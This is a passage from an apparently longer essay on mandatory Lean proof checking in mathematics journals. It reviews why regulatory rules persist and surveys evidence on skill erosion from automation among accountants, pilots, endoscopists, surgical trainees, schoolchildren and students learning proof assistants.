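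### Why some rules lasted

Trial registration and electronic records are now routine in medicine, while the Ministry of Defence gave up on compulsory proof. One abandoned rule cannot establish why rules fail, and the catalogue records only that new equipment no longer needed this one, but the timing is suggestive. ClinicalTrials.gov was already open to anyone when the medical editors announced their policy. The Ministry demanded proofs in 1991, but the first team to attempt everything it asked for did the work in 1996 and 1997, and the Ministry replaced that version of the standard in 1997. King and colleagues did not publish their evidence that proof was worth the effort until August 2000. If more suppliers had been able to meet the standard at the start, more of them might have defended it.

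The method's effectiveness seems to have mattered less than one would expect. SHOLIS succeeded by its builders' account, but the requirement still lapsed. Proving that Lean is more reliable than referees would therefore not be enough to keep a Lean rule in force if most authors struggled to comply.

A requirement is also easier to enforce if an editor or official can quickly tell whether somebody has complied. A clinical trial has a registration number and a record system has a certificate, but experts could argue for years about whether VIPER had a proof. Compliance with a Lean requirement would be fairly easy to check, although a person would still have to compare the formal statement with the paper.

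These cases suggest that a rule might last if it covered only papers whose background is already in Mathlib, because authors could meet it with existing tools. The same rule would look much more like 00-55 in a field whose basic definitions Mathlib lacks. Journals could start with the first kind of paper and extend the rule as the library grew. The Ministry did roughly the reverse, starting with the strictest version and then loosening it.

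A rule can also last because going back is too hard. Few hospitals could return to paper now, whatever their doctors think of the software. Mathematicians would be freer to change their minds, since a theorem that has a Lean proof can still have an ordinary one. A journal that dropped its Lean rule could rely on referees again, as long as it could find some who were still in the habit of checking proofs themselves.

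## Whether relying on a tool erodes professional skill

A journal that stopped requiring Lean proofs would need referees who could still check a proof by reading it. Whether it could find them depends on how well people keep a skill after a tool takes over the work that exercised it. Mathematicians have not used Lean widely for long enough to show this over a career. Accountants, airline pilots, doctors and schoolchildren got their tools earlier, and researchers have studied what they could still do without them.

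Relying on a tool can affect a skill in four ways. Experts may lose the skill because they stop using it. Novices may never acquire it, because the tool does the work they would have learned on. Skill may shift to another task, as people use the time they save to get better at it. Or there may be no loss that a test can detect. People use "deskilling" for both the expert's loss and the novice's, but an expert can refresh an old skill, whereas a novice needs a teacher who still has it.

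### Theories of deskilling

Harry Braverman, an American writer on labour, argued in 1974 that managers split skilled work into simple tasks to control it and hire cheaper workers. He thought workers lose skill because their employers gain from the loss. His account describes factories better than mathematics departments, where few people have a manager who divides up their work.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a different problem in 1983. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

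In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed a theory about experts who come to defer to a decision aid. As *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it, professionals are most likely to rely on an aid if the task is complex, they know the system well and it suits their way of thinking. The aid then does the detailed work that used to maintain their expertise, and even experienced auditors can lose that expertise.

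If Bainbridge is right, the loss of skill becomes apparent when the tool fails. The experts Arnold and Sutton describe could lose their skill for years while the tool works perfectly. Something like this happened at an accounting firm in northern Europe.

### The accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm of nearly 1,000 employees that did the accounting for other companies. One of the harder jobs was tracking how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value, because the tax rules differ from the accounting rules. For a machine that costs €10,000, the accounts might write off €1,000 a year, while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value. After one year the machine is worth €9,000 in the accounts and €7,500 for tax, and after two years €8,000 and €5,625. An accountant has to record every such difference, and a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

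In 2008 the firm bought a program that did all this and produced reports that matched the tax office's form. One accountant recalled that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The staff stopped checking the reports closely, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked a question, at least one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answer.

As a precaution, the firm had made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but one colleague admitted that she often stopped listening. The program could also show the reasoning behind its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at it.

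In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system so that every department would use the same one. The new system had no special functions for this job, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to do the work. The employee who had kept up with the rules was unhappy about the decision and soon left. The others relearned the task slowly by doing it, and one said that working through the figures by hand had made the process clearer.

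An experienced accountant at the firm, who had done the job by hand before 2008, now felt unsure how to do it. Two others had joined the department at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the finer points of the job.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, so the extent of the loss depends on their own recollections, and some of their trouble may have come from learning a new system. But the accountants brought up their lost skills themselves when the researchers were asking about automation in general, and few firms would willingly admit to losing skills.

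### Pilots in a simulator

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They could still handle the controls well but had become much worse at remembering procedures, working out their position and recognizing that something was wrong.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether automation has the same effect on pilots who fly regularly. They had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flight hours, fly a simulator with different automatic systems switched off.

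The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. When they had to fly the arrival without either, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

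The pilots found navigation much harder. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that tracks the route and had them navigate by radio beacon, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment correctly, but only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six took the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. The worst mistakes came when pilots stopped consulting their charts and lost track of what they had to do next.

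The researchers also blocked the airspeed sensors, so every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Most then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures.

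Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying without either aid. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suspect that the pilots who navigated badly had got out of the habit of following the flight while the computer did the work. Some pilots may also be less attentive than others, with or without automation.

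The study tested volunteer pilots once, and nobody had recorded how well they navigated before they flew automated aircraft. The copilot in the simulator was told not to point out mistakes, though a real colleague would. The study therefore shows that experienced pilots are poor at a skill they once learned, but it does not prove that automation is the cause. The 1971 experiment had earlier scores for comparison, and it found the same difference between handling the controls and keeping track.

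### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Because the centres then used it only on some days, the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

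The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). The fall was statistically significant, even after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

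There are good reasons to doubt that the AI was responsible. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres saw patients from their waiting lists instead. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the result.

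The AI-assisted colonoscopies support that suspicion. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% they had previously found without AI. A meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials found that such systems normally raise detection by about eight percentage points. Since doctors did worse than before even with AI, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that regular use of AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, and that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who were already affected.

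About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate dropped from an unusually high 37.5% to 22.4%. Groups that score very well in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, even if nothing has changed in between. The number of advanced adenomas detected, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

Two 2026 studies did not find a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It counted polyps of at least 5 mm, which a doctor can record without waiting for the laboratory.

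| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their rate was also higher after AI than before it, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the colonoscopies. The experienced doctors did about equally well throughout. Their odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). A small loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the evidence about them is weaker.

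The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed Japanese doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

Yuichi Mori, who took part in both the Polish and the Norwegian research, and his Norwegian colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. This is plausible, because doctors with 28 years of practice are unlikely to forget how to recognize an adenoma in three months, particularly if they still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. They could easily have become less watchful, though. In an earlier experiment, radiologists reading mammograms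 missed more cancers when they expected AI support. Doctors can recover from a lapse of attention much faster than from a loss of skill, but either could cause them to miss an adenoma in the meantime.

A referee who knew that a kernel had accepted a paper's theorems might skim the written argument for the same reason.

### Surgeons who got too little practice

Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied surgical trainees who were still learning to operate. In an open operation the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a trainee has to take part. With a surgical robot, one surgeon controls all the instruments from a console, so the trainee is optional and often watches from a second console or holds a suction tool. The university's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020) reports Beane's estimate that trainees get ten to twenty times less practice with the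 robot. When they did operate, senior surgeons corrected them constantly and kept taking back control.

Beane's paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) draws on two years of observation at five hospitals and on interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. He watched 478 hours of surgery across 94 operations, according to an extract from his account in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). Very few trainees became confident and competent at robotic surgery, and those who did had found ways around the official training. Some concentrated on robotic surgery while still at medical school, some spent long hours on simulators and watching videos, and some operated with hardly any supervision.

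Beane's evidence concerns how little trainee surgeons practised. He did not score their skill after they qualified or count their patients' complications. He also chose well-known teaching hospitals, which might train people better than most. But the trainees practised so much less that it would be surprising if their skill were unaffected, and the hospitals still licensed them to use the robot.

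The loss happened even though the senior surgeons remained as skilled as ever. A profession in this situation can look healthy for many years, until its experts retire. According to *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medical expertise, automation deprives trainees of repetition and correction, which they don't get by watching.

### Pupils with calculators

Teachers worried for decades that calculators would stop children from learning arithmetic, and researchers tested this many times. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews two meta-analyses, one by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) and one by Aimee Ellington (2003), which together cover 133 studies from 1969 to 2002.

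The effect sizes below are the differences, in standard deviations, between the average scores of pupils who had used calculators and those who had not.

| Test of calculation skills | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| No calculators in the test | +0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculators in the test | +0.64 (29 studies) | +0.32 (19 studies) |

An effect of −0.02 would put the average calculator user at about the 49th percentile of the other group, a negligible loss. When pupils could also use a calculator in the test, the effect was +0.32, which put the average user at about the 63rd percentile. Both meta-analyses also found small gains in problem solving.

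Hembree and Dessart found one exception, among nine- and ten-year-olds. Across seven studies, calculator users of that age did worse by 0.15 standard deviations. Children of that age are still learning to calculate, so calculators may replace practice they need. The 2007 results of an international comparison of schools fit this explanation. In countries that did not restrict calculators, Year 5 pupils did worse and Year 9 pupils did better than in countries that banned them, although countries differ in many other ways.

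How teachers used the calculators seems to have mattered a lot. In a project in England called Calculator-Aware Number, teachers also taught children to calculate in their heads and to decide when they needed a calculator. A later comparison found that these children were more fluent at arithmetic than others and used calculators less often.

These findings are reassuring only about the short term. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), an earlier version of the same analysis, had too little data to show whether pupils retained their skills. Most studies tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended. The pupils were also still having arithmetic lessons, unlike an accountant whose software has done the calculations for seven years.

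### Whether the skill moves elsewhere

Supporters of automation usually answer that people will use the time saved for something better. The accounting firm's managers expected this, and its team leader was pleased that the program freed his staff for other work. But nobody measured whether the accountants became better at anything else.

The closest thing to a measured transfer of skill is the small gain in problem solving among calculator users. Some of the surgical trainees also shifted their skill in a sense, because they concentrated on the robot in medical school and became good at it while their general medical training suffered. Beane says in his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, that each way of getting around the official training also had unintended bad consequences for the profession.

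Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills are not worth keeping. Few drivers still need to change gear by hand, and making them all practise would waste time. By the same reasoning, mathematicians could forget how to check routine algebra once a kernel does it reliably. This would not apply to a skill they still need for judging whether a formal statement means what it should.

### What seems to protect a skill

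The studies differ too much to combine, but they can be sorted by outcome and by three conditions that might explain it: whether people kept practising without the tool, whether they could see how it reached its results, and whether anyone needed the skill if the tool failed.

| People and skill | Outcome | Practice without the tool | Reasoning on view | When the skill was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
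| Experienced accountants | lost | none for seven years | yes, but rarely read | after the firm removed the program |
| Accountants who joined later | never fully learned | none | yes, but rarely read | after the firm removed the program |
| Pilots, navigation | probably lost | none | a map of the route | if the computer fails |
| Pilots, handling the controls | mostly kept | some | instructions only | if the autopilot fails |
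| Polish endoscopists | lower detection, cause uncertain | 47% of procedures | no | on days without AI |
| Norwegian endoscopists | no clear loss | resumed after AI | no | after the AI was gone |
| Surgical trainees | mostly never learned | a tenth to a twentieth of the usual amount | not relevant | in every operation they led |
| Self-taught trainees | moved from general medicine to the robot | a great deal, often unsupervised | not relevant | in every operation they led |
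| Schoolchildren, arithmetic | no average loss | lessons continued | no | in tests without calculators |

The evidence is strongest that practice preserves skill. People who did not practise did badly, except at handling an aircraft, which pilots learn so thoroughly at the start that they can do it almost without thinking. The ability to keep track of a long procedure fades much faster. Checking a proof is closer to following a long procedure, because the reader has to remember which assumptions are in force and what remains to be shown.

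The Polish doctors kept practising and still did worse, which does not fit easily with the idea that practice preserves skill. If the AI caused the decline, the likelier explanation is that they paid less attention, which practice alone would not have prevented. If the waiting-list patients caused it, the decline is not evidence about skill.

The evidence that explanations help is much weaker. Budzyń and colleagues recommend that researchers try AI systems that explain their suggestions, but the accountants had an explanation for every figure and ignored it. They had no reason to read it while the figures were right. Lean shows its users the assumptions and goals at each step of a proof, but an author whose AI system wrote the proof could ignore them just as easily.

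The damage from losing a skill depends less on the loss itself than on whether someone needs the skill when the tool fails. That need also affects how soon people notice the loss. The accountants' program worked so well for seven years that neither they nor their managers discovered the problem until the program was gone. Beane describes the opposite case in his thesis, where surgical teams sometimes had to use a badly maintained robot. Their patients did as well as others because the staff worked harder to make up for its faults. Teams that occasionally use a faulty machine have a reason to keep their skills, so very reliable tools may erode skill the most.

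Aviation authorities deal with loss of skill by requiring practice. A pilot who has not flown on instruments for six months must regain the necessary experience before doing so again. But such a rule protects only the skills people practise, as the airline pilots who had rehearsed a few familiar failures found in the simulator.

### One tool or several

None of these studies separates the effect of a monopoly from the effect of automation in general. Each group of endoscopists used a single company's system, and nobody compared them with colleagues who had several to choose from. The accountants lost their skill by relying on a specialized program that their firm was free to drop, so skill loss does not require a monopoly. The architects who complained about Revit objected to its price and slow development, and their letters do not measure what they could still design without it.

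A monopoly could still make the consequences worse. The accounting firm could relearn its task partly because other companies still did such work by hand. If every accountant in the country had relied on the same program for thirty years, there would have been far fewer people to ask, and if the program failed, every accountant would have needed help in the same week. The same fear is reasonable for Lean, but it is based on how monopolies work, not on a measured case.

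Researchers could test whether relying on one tool erodes skill more than relying on several. They could compare hospitals in regions that use one AI system with hospitals in regions that use several, and record what the doctors detect without help. The difference might be small, because a referee would get no more practice if two competing proof assistants did all the checking than if one did.

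## What mathematicians would stop practising and what they would learn

The pilots in the simulator could still handle the aircraft but had trouble navigating, so a tool can weaken one skill without weakening another. Mathematicians also rely on several skills. The doctoral student has to find proofs, write them so that others can follow, judge other people's proofs, sense when a claim is wrong, and choose definitions. The table gives a forecast of how much practice each skill would get, compared with now, if journals required a checked proof.

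| Skill | Author formalizes by hand | AI system formalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | about the same | less, if the AI also fills gaps in the argument |
| Writing for readers | more explicit steps, but less time to explain | depends on whether journals still ask for it |
| Judging another's proof | less | less |
| Sensing that a claim is wrong | about the same | less |
| Choosing definitions | much more | more, if the author reads them |

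The rule itself would most harm mathematicians' ability to judge other people's proofs. They learn this by refereeing and reading papers closely, and the rule is meant to spare referees that work. The Harvard mathematician Mark Kisin thinks another kind of judging could become more common. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, he suggests that mathematics may come to resemble an English department, where people mostly study literature that others wrote. Mathematicians would analyse AI proofs and teach them in seminars. But they would probably be less watchful for mistakes once a proof assistant had checked the proofs.

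Experienced readers often doubt a proof before they find an error in it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, compare this to smell. A proof smells better if it makes clear which steps are difficult, because a misplaced sign rarely ruins an argument with a sound strategy. They worry that AI systems trained only for formal correctness will write "odorless" proofs, which look well written and may pass a checker but give little insight. Such proofs would deprive readers of this signal even if no journal required Lean, and a requirement would partly make up for the loss.

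Mathematicians would still need a sense for false claims, because a kernel can reject a bad proof without showing that the statement is false. Without that sense, they could spend days trying to prove a false lemma, a risk the agents in the Fermat run also faced. Intuition can also lead to new theorems. Bessis writes that his best theorem came to him one morning, with a proof so obvious that he added the result to the last slide of a talk. He never wrote the proof down, so other mathematicians have to rely on his confidence in it.

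AI is the main threat to mathematicians' skill at finding proofs, whether or not proof assistants become compulsory. Small lemmas can take a mathematician hours or weeks to prove, and an author who already uses an AI system to formalize a paper can easily ask it to prove them too. A rule requiring proof assistants would ensure that nearly every author used such a system.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

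The best evidence that formalizing can teach an expert something comes from Peter Scholze. He and Dustin Clausen were developing a theory for doing analysis, the study of limits and continuous functions, with the tools of algebra. The theory depended on a theorem about unusual spaces, and Scholze was not sure his proof was correct.

In these spaces one can measure the size of a vector (x, y) as |x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ, where p is between 0 and 1. Take p = ½. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), has size √½ + √½, or about 1.41. The set of vectors of size at most 1 is therefore not convex, meaning a straight line between two of its points can leave the set. Many standard methods of analysis need convexity. The theorem is that, for a large class of such spaces, certain algebraic obstructions called Ext groups are all zero.

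Johan Commelin wanted to formalize the proof but feared that he would spend two years on it and other mathematicians would not care, because Scholze had already proved the theorem. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Scholze to say publicly that the work was important, and Scholze did so on Buzzard's blog. The team reached its first target within six months and finished about a year later. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) names Commelin as leader, credits Adam Topaz with much of the algebra, and lists 16 other contributors to the formalization. Scholze helped with the mathematics throughout.

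In a second post on Buzzard's blog, in June 2021, Scholze described what he had learned. When he was looking for the proof, he had been unable to keep all its objects in his head at once, and Lean's display of the current goal solved that problem for the people formalizing it. They also found a slip that worried him for a day but needed only a small repair. The proof used a size defined as the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, but did not account for the possibility that no number in the set equals the bound. For example, the numbers 1 + 1/n have greatest lower bound 1, but none of them is 1.

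He also came to understand why his proof worked, which he had not known when he wrote it. The team had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry, and this made him see that the argument turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers.

Hanna, Larvor and Yan, in *Using the Proof Assistant Lean in Undergraduate Mathematics Classrooms*, credit the exchange between Scholze and the Lean users with deepening his understanding. But this was a single, exceptionally difficult proof, and few authors will have 18 people questioning them about every step.

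### What a statistician learned from AI-written Lean

Coretto argues most explicitly against the fear that automation erodes skill. He says he learned more about five classical results from formalizing them than from any derivation by hand, although he had known them for years. But three AI tools wrote the 2,840 lines of Lean code, while he chose the claims and read the statements.

Most of Coretto's effort went into deciding exactly what each theorem assumed. One theorem is that the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that best fits the data, approaches the true value as data accumulate. The informal argument assumes that a function measuring average fit has its only maximum at the true value. In Lean, Coretto also had to assume that, for any given distance, the function is lower than its maximum by at least some fixed amount at every point that far or farther from the true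 value.

The function −θ²/(1 + θ⁴) shows why. Its only maximum is 0, at θ = 0, but it rises back towards 0 as θ grows, so a tiny random error in the data could put the estimate very far from the true value. Specialists knew the stronger condition, but a reader can work through the usual argument without noticing where it is needed.

Coretto also wrote a true but almost trivial statement. The LASSO method estimates many coefficients at once, and its guarantee of accuracy fails only with small probability. In his first version, he fixed the number p of coefficients and claimed that the probability of failure was at most c/p for some constant c. One can always choose c = p, which makes the bound 1, and no probability exceeds 1. The file compiled, and a proof of the statement would have too. Coretto caught the mistake by reading the statement.

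That is a good example of the skill mathematicians would practise more if proof assistants were compulsory. It is weaker evidence that people can learn the skill this way, because Coretto came to the project knowing what a useful bound looks like. He reports his own impression, and nobody tested him before and after.

### Students who learn proof with a proof assistant

Most of the students in these studies typed their own formal proofs. The survey *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025) found relatively few studies of whether this helps with proofs on paper. One of them, by Thoma and Iannone, reported that students who used Lean used formal notation more accurately and were better at dividing a proof into smaller goals, but its sample was small. Hanna and colleagues watched three undergraduates prove a statement about double negation and found that Lean let them take different routes.

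For *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara (2025) taught volunteers at the University of Zurich for eleven weeks, then interviewed five students who had used Lean and four who had not. Coretto summarizes this study and two others as finding that students used more precise mathematical language, but that the time Lean took and its syntax kept most students from engaging with it.

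*The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison from a first-year course at Utrecht University. Waterproof is a program that runs on Rocq and has students write proofs in restricted English, so that they resemble ordinary proofs. The study compared 16 students who had completed at least five exercises in Waterproof with 46 in classes that did not use it. All took the same quiz in the second week.

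Students who used Waterproof spelled out more of their reasoning on the quiz. They announced the cases of an argument 4.3 times on average, against 2.8 in the other classes. They also named an example more often when proving that something exists, as in "Choose y := 14". The habit could last. One student's final exam, written in Dutch, still confirmed that a chosen element belonged to the right set, as Waterproof requires. Their grades were not significantly higher after the researchers adjusted for earlier results and other differences (p ≈ 0.10).

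The students chose whether to use Waterproof, so it may have attracted the keener ones, which could explain much of the difference. Among those studying only mathematics, users averaged 6.12 on the quiz and classmates who barely used it averaged 5.75. Together they averaged about 5.96, the same as mathematics students in the other classes. Very few students kept using Waterproof after the fourth week.

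These studies suggest that writing formal proofs can make students' paper proofs more explicit. They don't cover students who let an AI system write the formal proof. The Zurich teachers switched off GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, because it made some exercises too easy.

In a trial published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school performed without AI after practising with it. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than pupils without AI on practice problems, but 17% worse in the exam that followed, which they took without the chatbot. Another group had a chatbot instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. They did more than twice as well as the pupils without AI in practice and about equally well in the exam. School algebra is very different from research mathematics, but unlike the proof-assistant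 studies, the trial had a large sample and did not let participants choose their own group.

### Details worth practising

Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, doubts that mathematicians can hand over the details and still understand the mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that his own understanding comes from "getting your hands dirty" rather than from the bigger picture. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto can imagine understanding a result as a whole without all its details, but says he would have to learn to accept the feeling. Working with AI has also persuaded him that much of what he considers difficult mathematics consists of combining known facts in standard ways. If so, mathematicians get most of their practice from routine lemmas, and AI could take over many of them.

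Heather Macbeth, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes Lean proofs, argues that a good deal of research mathematics is computation, and that mathematicians can concentrate on the ideas when Lean's tactics do that part. But in a 2025 talk, *Proofs and the tools they use*, she also asked whether systems that prove lemmas at the push of a button would impede understanding if their proofs were terrible.

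Mathematicians had a similar argument about algebra in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton thought that people who replaced geometric reasoning with symbols could not really understand what they were doing, and he held back his calculus until he could present it geometrically. Geometric intuition did decline, and mathematicians gained most of modern analysis. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who adopted algebra still did it themselves, so they replaced one practised skill with another. An author who passes a whole proof to an AI system may not practise any skill in place of writing proofs.

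Formalizing by hand also involves work that teaches no mathematics, because some of the details concern only the software. Bottoni and colleagues explain that if a student knows that x = 3 and has to prove that 3 = x, Lean will not accept the first equation as a proof of the second until the student swaps the sides with a command called `symm`. Alper (2025), in *Embracing AI and Formalization*, calls Lean extremely finicky and hard even to install, though he found it exhilarating when a proof finally compiled.

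This kind of distraction worries Stephanie Dick. Quanta Magazine quotes her without describing any of the cases she has found, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. AI systems that handle Lean's syntax should reduce this distraction, which is a reason to let them write the code.

### Who deals with the gaps

The reported gains include those of Scholze and Coretto, who did not type their own proofs. Like the students, they had to deal with the problem when the formal proof got stuck or a statement looked odd. Scholze answered questions from the people writing the code, and Coretto read the statements his AI tools produced. Fukui found the hole in his magic-square argument in the same way, by following his AI agents closely.

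Authors could meet a requirement without that kind of attention. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (UW PLSE, 2026) describes how a researcher installed Lean, read some documentation and had Claude formalize a paper he had already written with colleagues. Dmitriy Traytel did much the same with his cousin's paper, and authors who wanted only to satisfy a journal could do so too.

In 2021 the people formalizing Scholze's proof had to work out how to fix his mistake about the greatest lower bound, and he heard about it. If the doctoral student's paper contained a similar mistake, an AI agent in late 2026 would probably repair it, and the student would receive a finished file without learning that anything had been wrong. Even with Blanchet's program, the student might not have been consulted, because the repair would have changed only a step in the proof.

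Students in this position would practise instructing an AI system and, if conscientious, comparing formal statements with informal ones. Coretto believes that stating claims and reading hypotheses is becoming the theorist's job. People probably can't learn to do that well without having proved a good deal themselves.

Hanna and colleagues quote Terence Tao's account of how mathematicians develop. Beginners work from examples and loose intuition, learn to be precise and formal in the later undergraduate and early graduate years, and then return to intuition, now supported by rigorous theory. An AI system that supplied all the rigour could let a student skip the middle stage. Klowden and Tao report that many students already turn to AI almost immediately for their coursework. Like the accountants who joined their firm after the software arrived, such students might have no earlier skill to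 recover.

### Keeping unaided work in training

Since 2022, Alper has run projects at the University of Washington in which undergraduates learn Lean by formalizing basic results. He wrote in 2025 that computers would soon be able to do the homework and exam problems in every undergraduate mathematics course, and that teachers had to rethink both. AI systems can now do the formalizing too, so students learn from such projects only if they do the work themselves.

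Coretto proposes that each doctoral student formalize the statement, but not the proof, of one theorem from their own reading. This would give students practice in choosing definitions and reading hypotheses, and it would stay useful even if AI wrote all the proofs. It would not teach them to find proofs. Coretto knows of no study that has tested such training on doctoral students.

Existing courses suggest ways to protect the other skills. Teachers can switch off AI assistance while students are learning, as in Zurich, or choose tools that only give hints. The Utrecht course combined Waterproof with quizzes in class and a written final exam, so students also had to write proofs without Waterproof. Supervisors could ask doctoral students to prove a lemma from their thesis at the board, a smaller version of Tao's expert-level talk.

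Students would need separate exercises in judging proofs. An examiner could give them a proof with a mistake in it, such as the false factorization of x³ − x² − x + 1 that ChatGPT silently corrected, and ask them to find the mistake. Such an exercise is easy to set and hard to pass just by recognizing good style.

Mathematicians sit no more examinations after the doctorate, and much of their practice in checking proofs then comes from refereeing. A journal that required Lean could still send a sample of its papers, perhaps one in twenty, to referees who must check the written argument without seeing the formal proof. Referees might resent the work if they thought it was only an exercise, but it would also be useful, because the written argument can be wrong even when Lean has accepted the theorem.
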